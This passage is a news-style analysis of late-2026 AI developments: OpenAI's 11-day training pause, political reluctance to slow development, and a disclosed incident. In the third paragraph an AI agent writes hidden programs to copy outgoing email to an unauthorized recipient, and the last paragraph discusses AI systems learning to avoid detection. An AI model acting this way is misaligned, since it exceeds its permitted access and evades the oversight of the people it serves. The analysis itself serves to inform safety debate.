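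The warnings did much less to slow AI development. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, and at that pace it grows about 6 percent in 11 days. Because OpenAI gave up so little progress, the pause is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a long delay. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, an 11-day pause would mean forgoing a gain of nearly 30 percent, so companies would have more reason to keep going just as the danger increased.

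Governments did not force a longer pause. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers. But Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, Condon reported. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that significant losses of control were already happening. Hindustan Times wrote that companies keep calling for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused twice, but a pause at one company does not stop its rivals.

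On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. OpenAI was not sure of the cause, but thought it might be a safety measure, training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

Christiano warned in *What failure looks like* that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Companies that fix every failure they notice will be left with the ones they missed, including any by systems that have learned to avoid detection. A few months without visible failures after the repairs of 2026 could therefore mean either that the repairs worked or that the remaining problems were harder to see.
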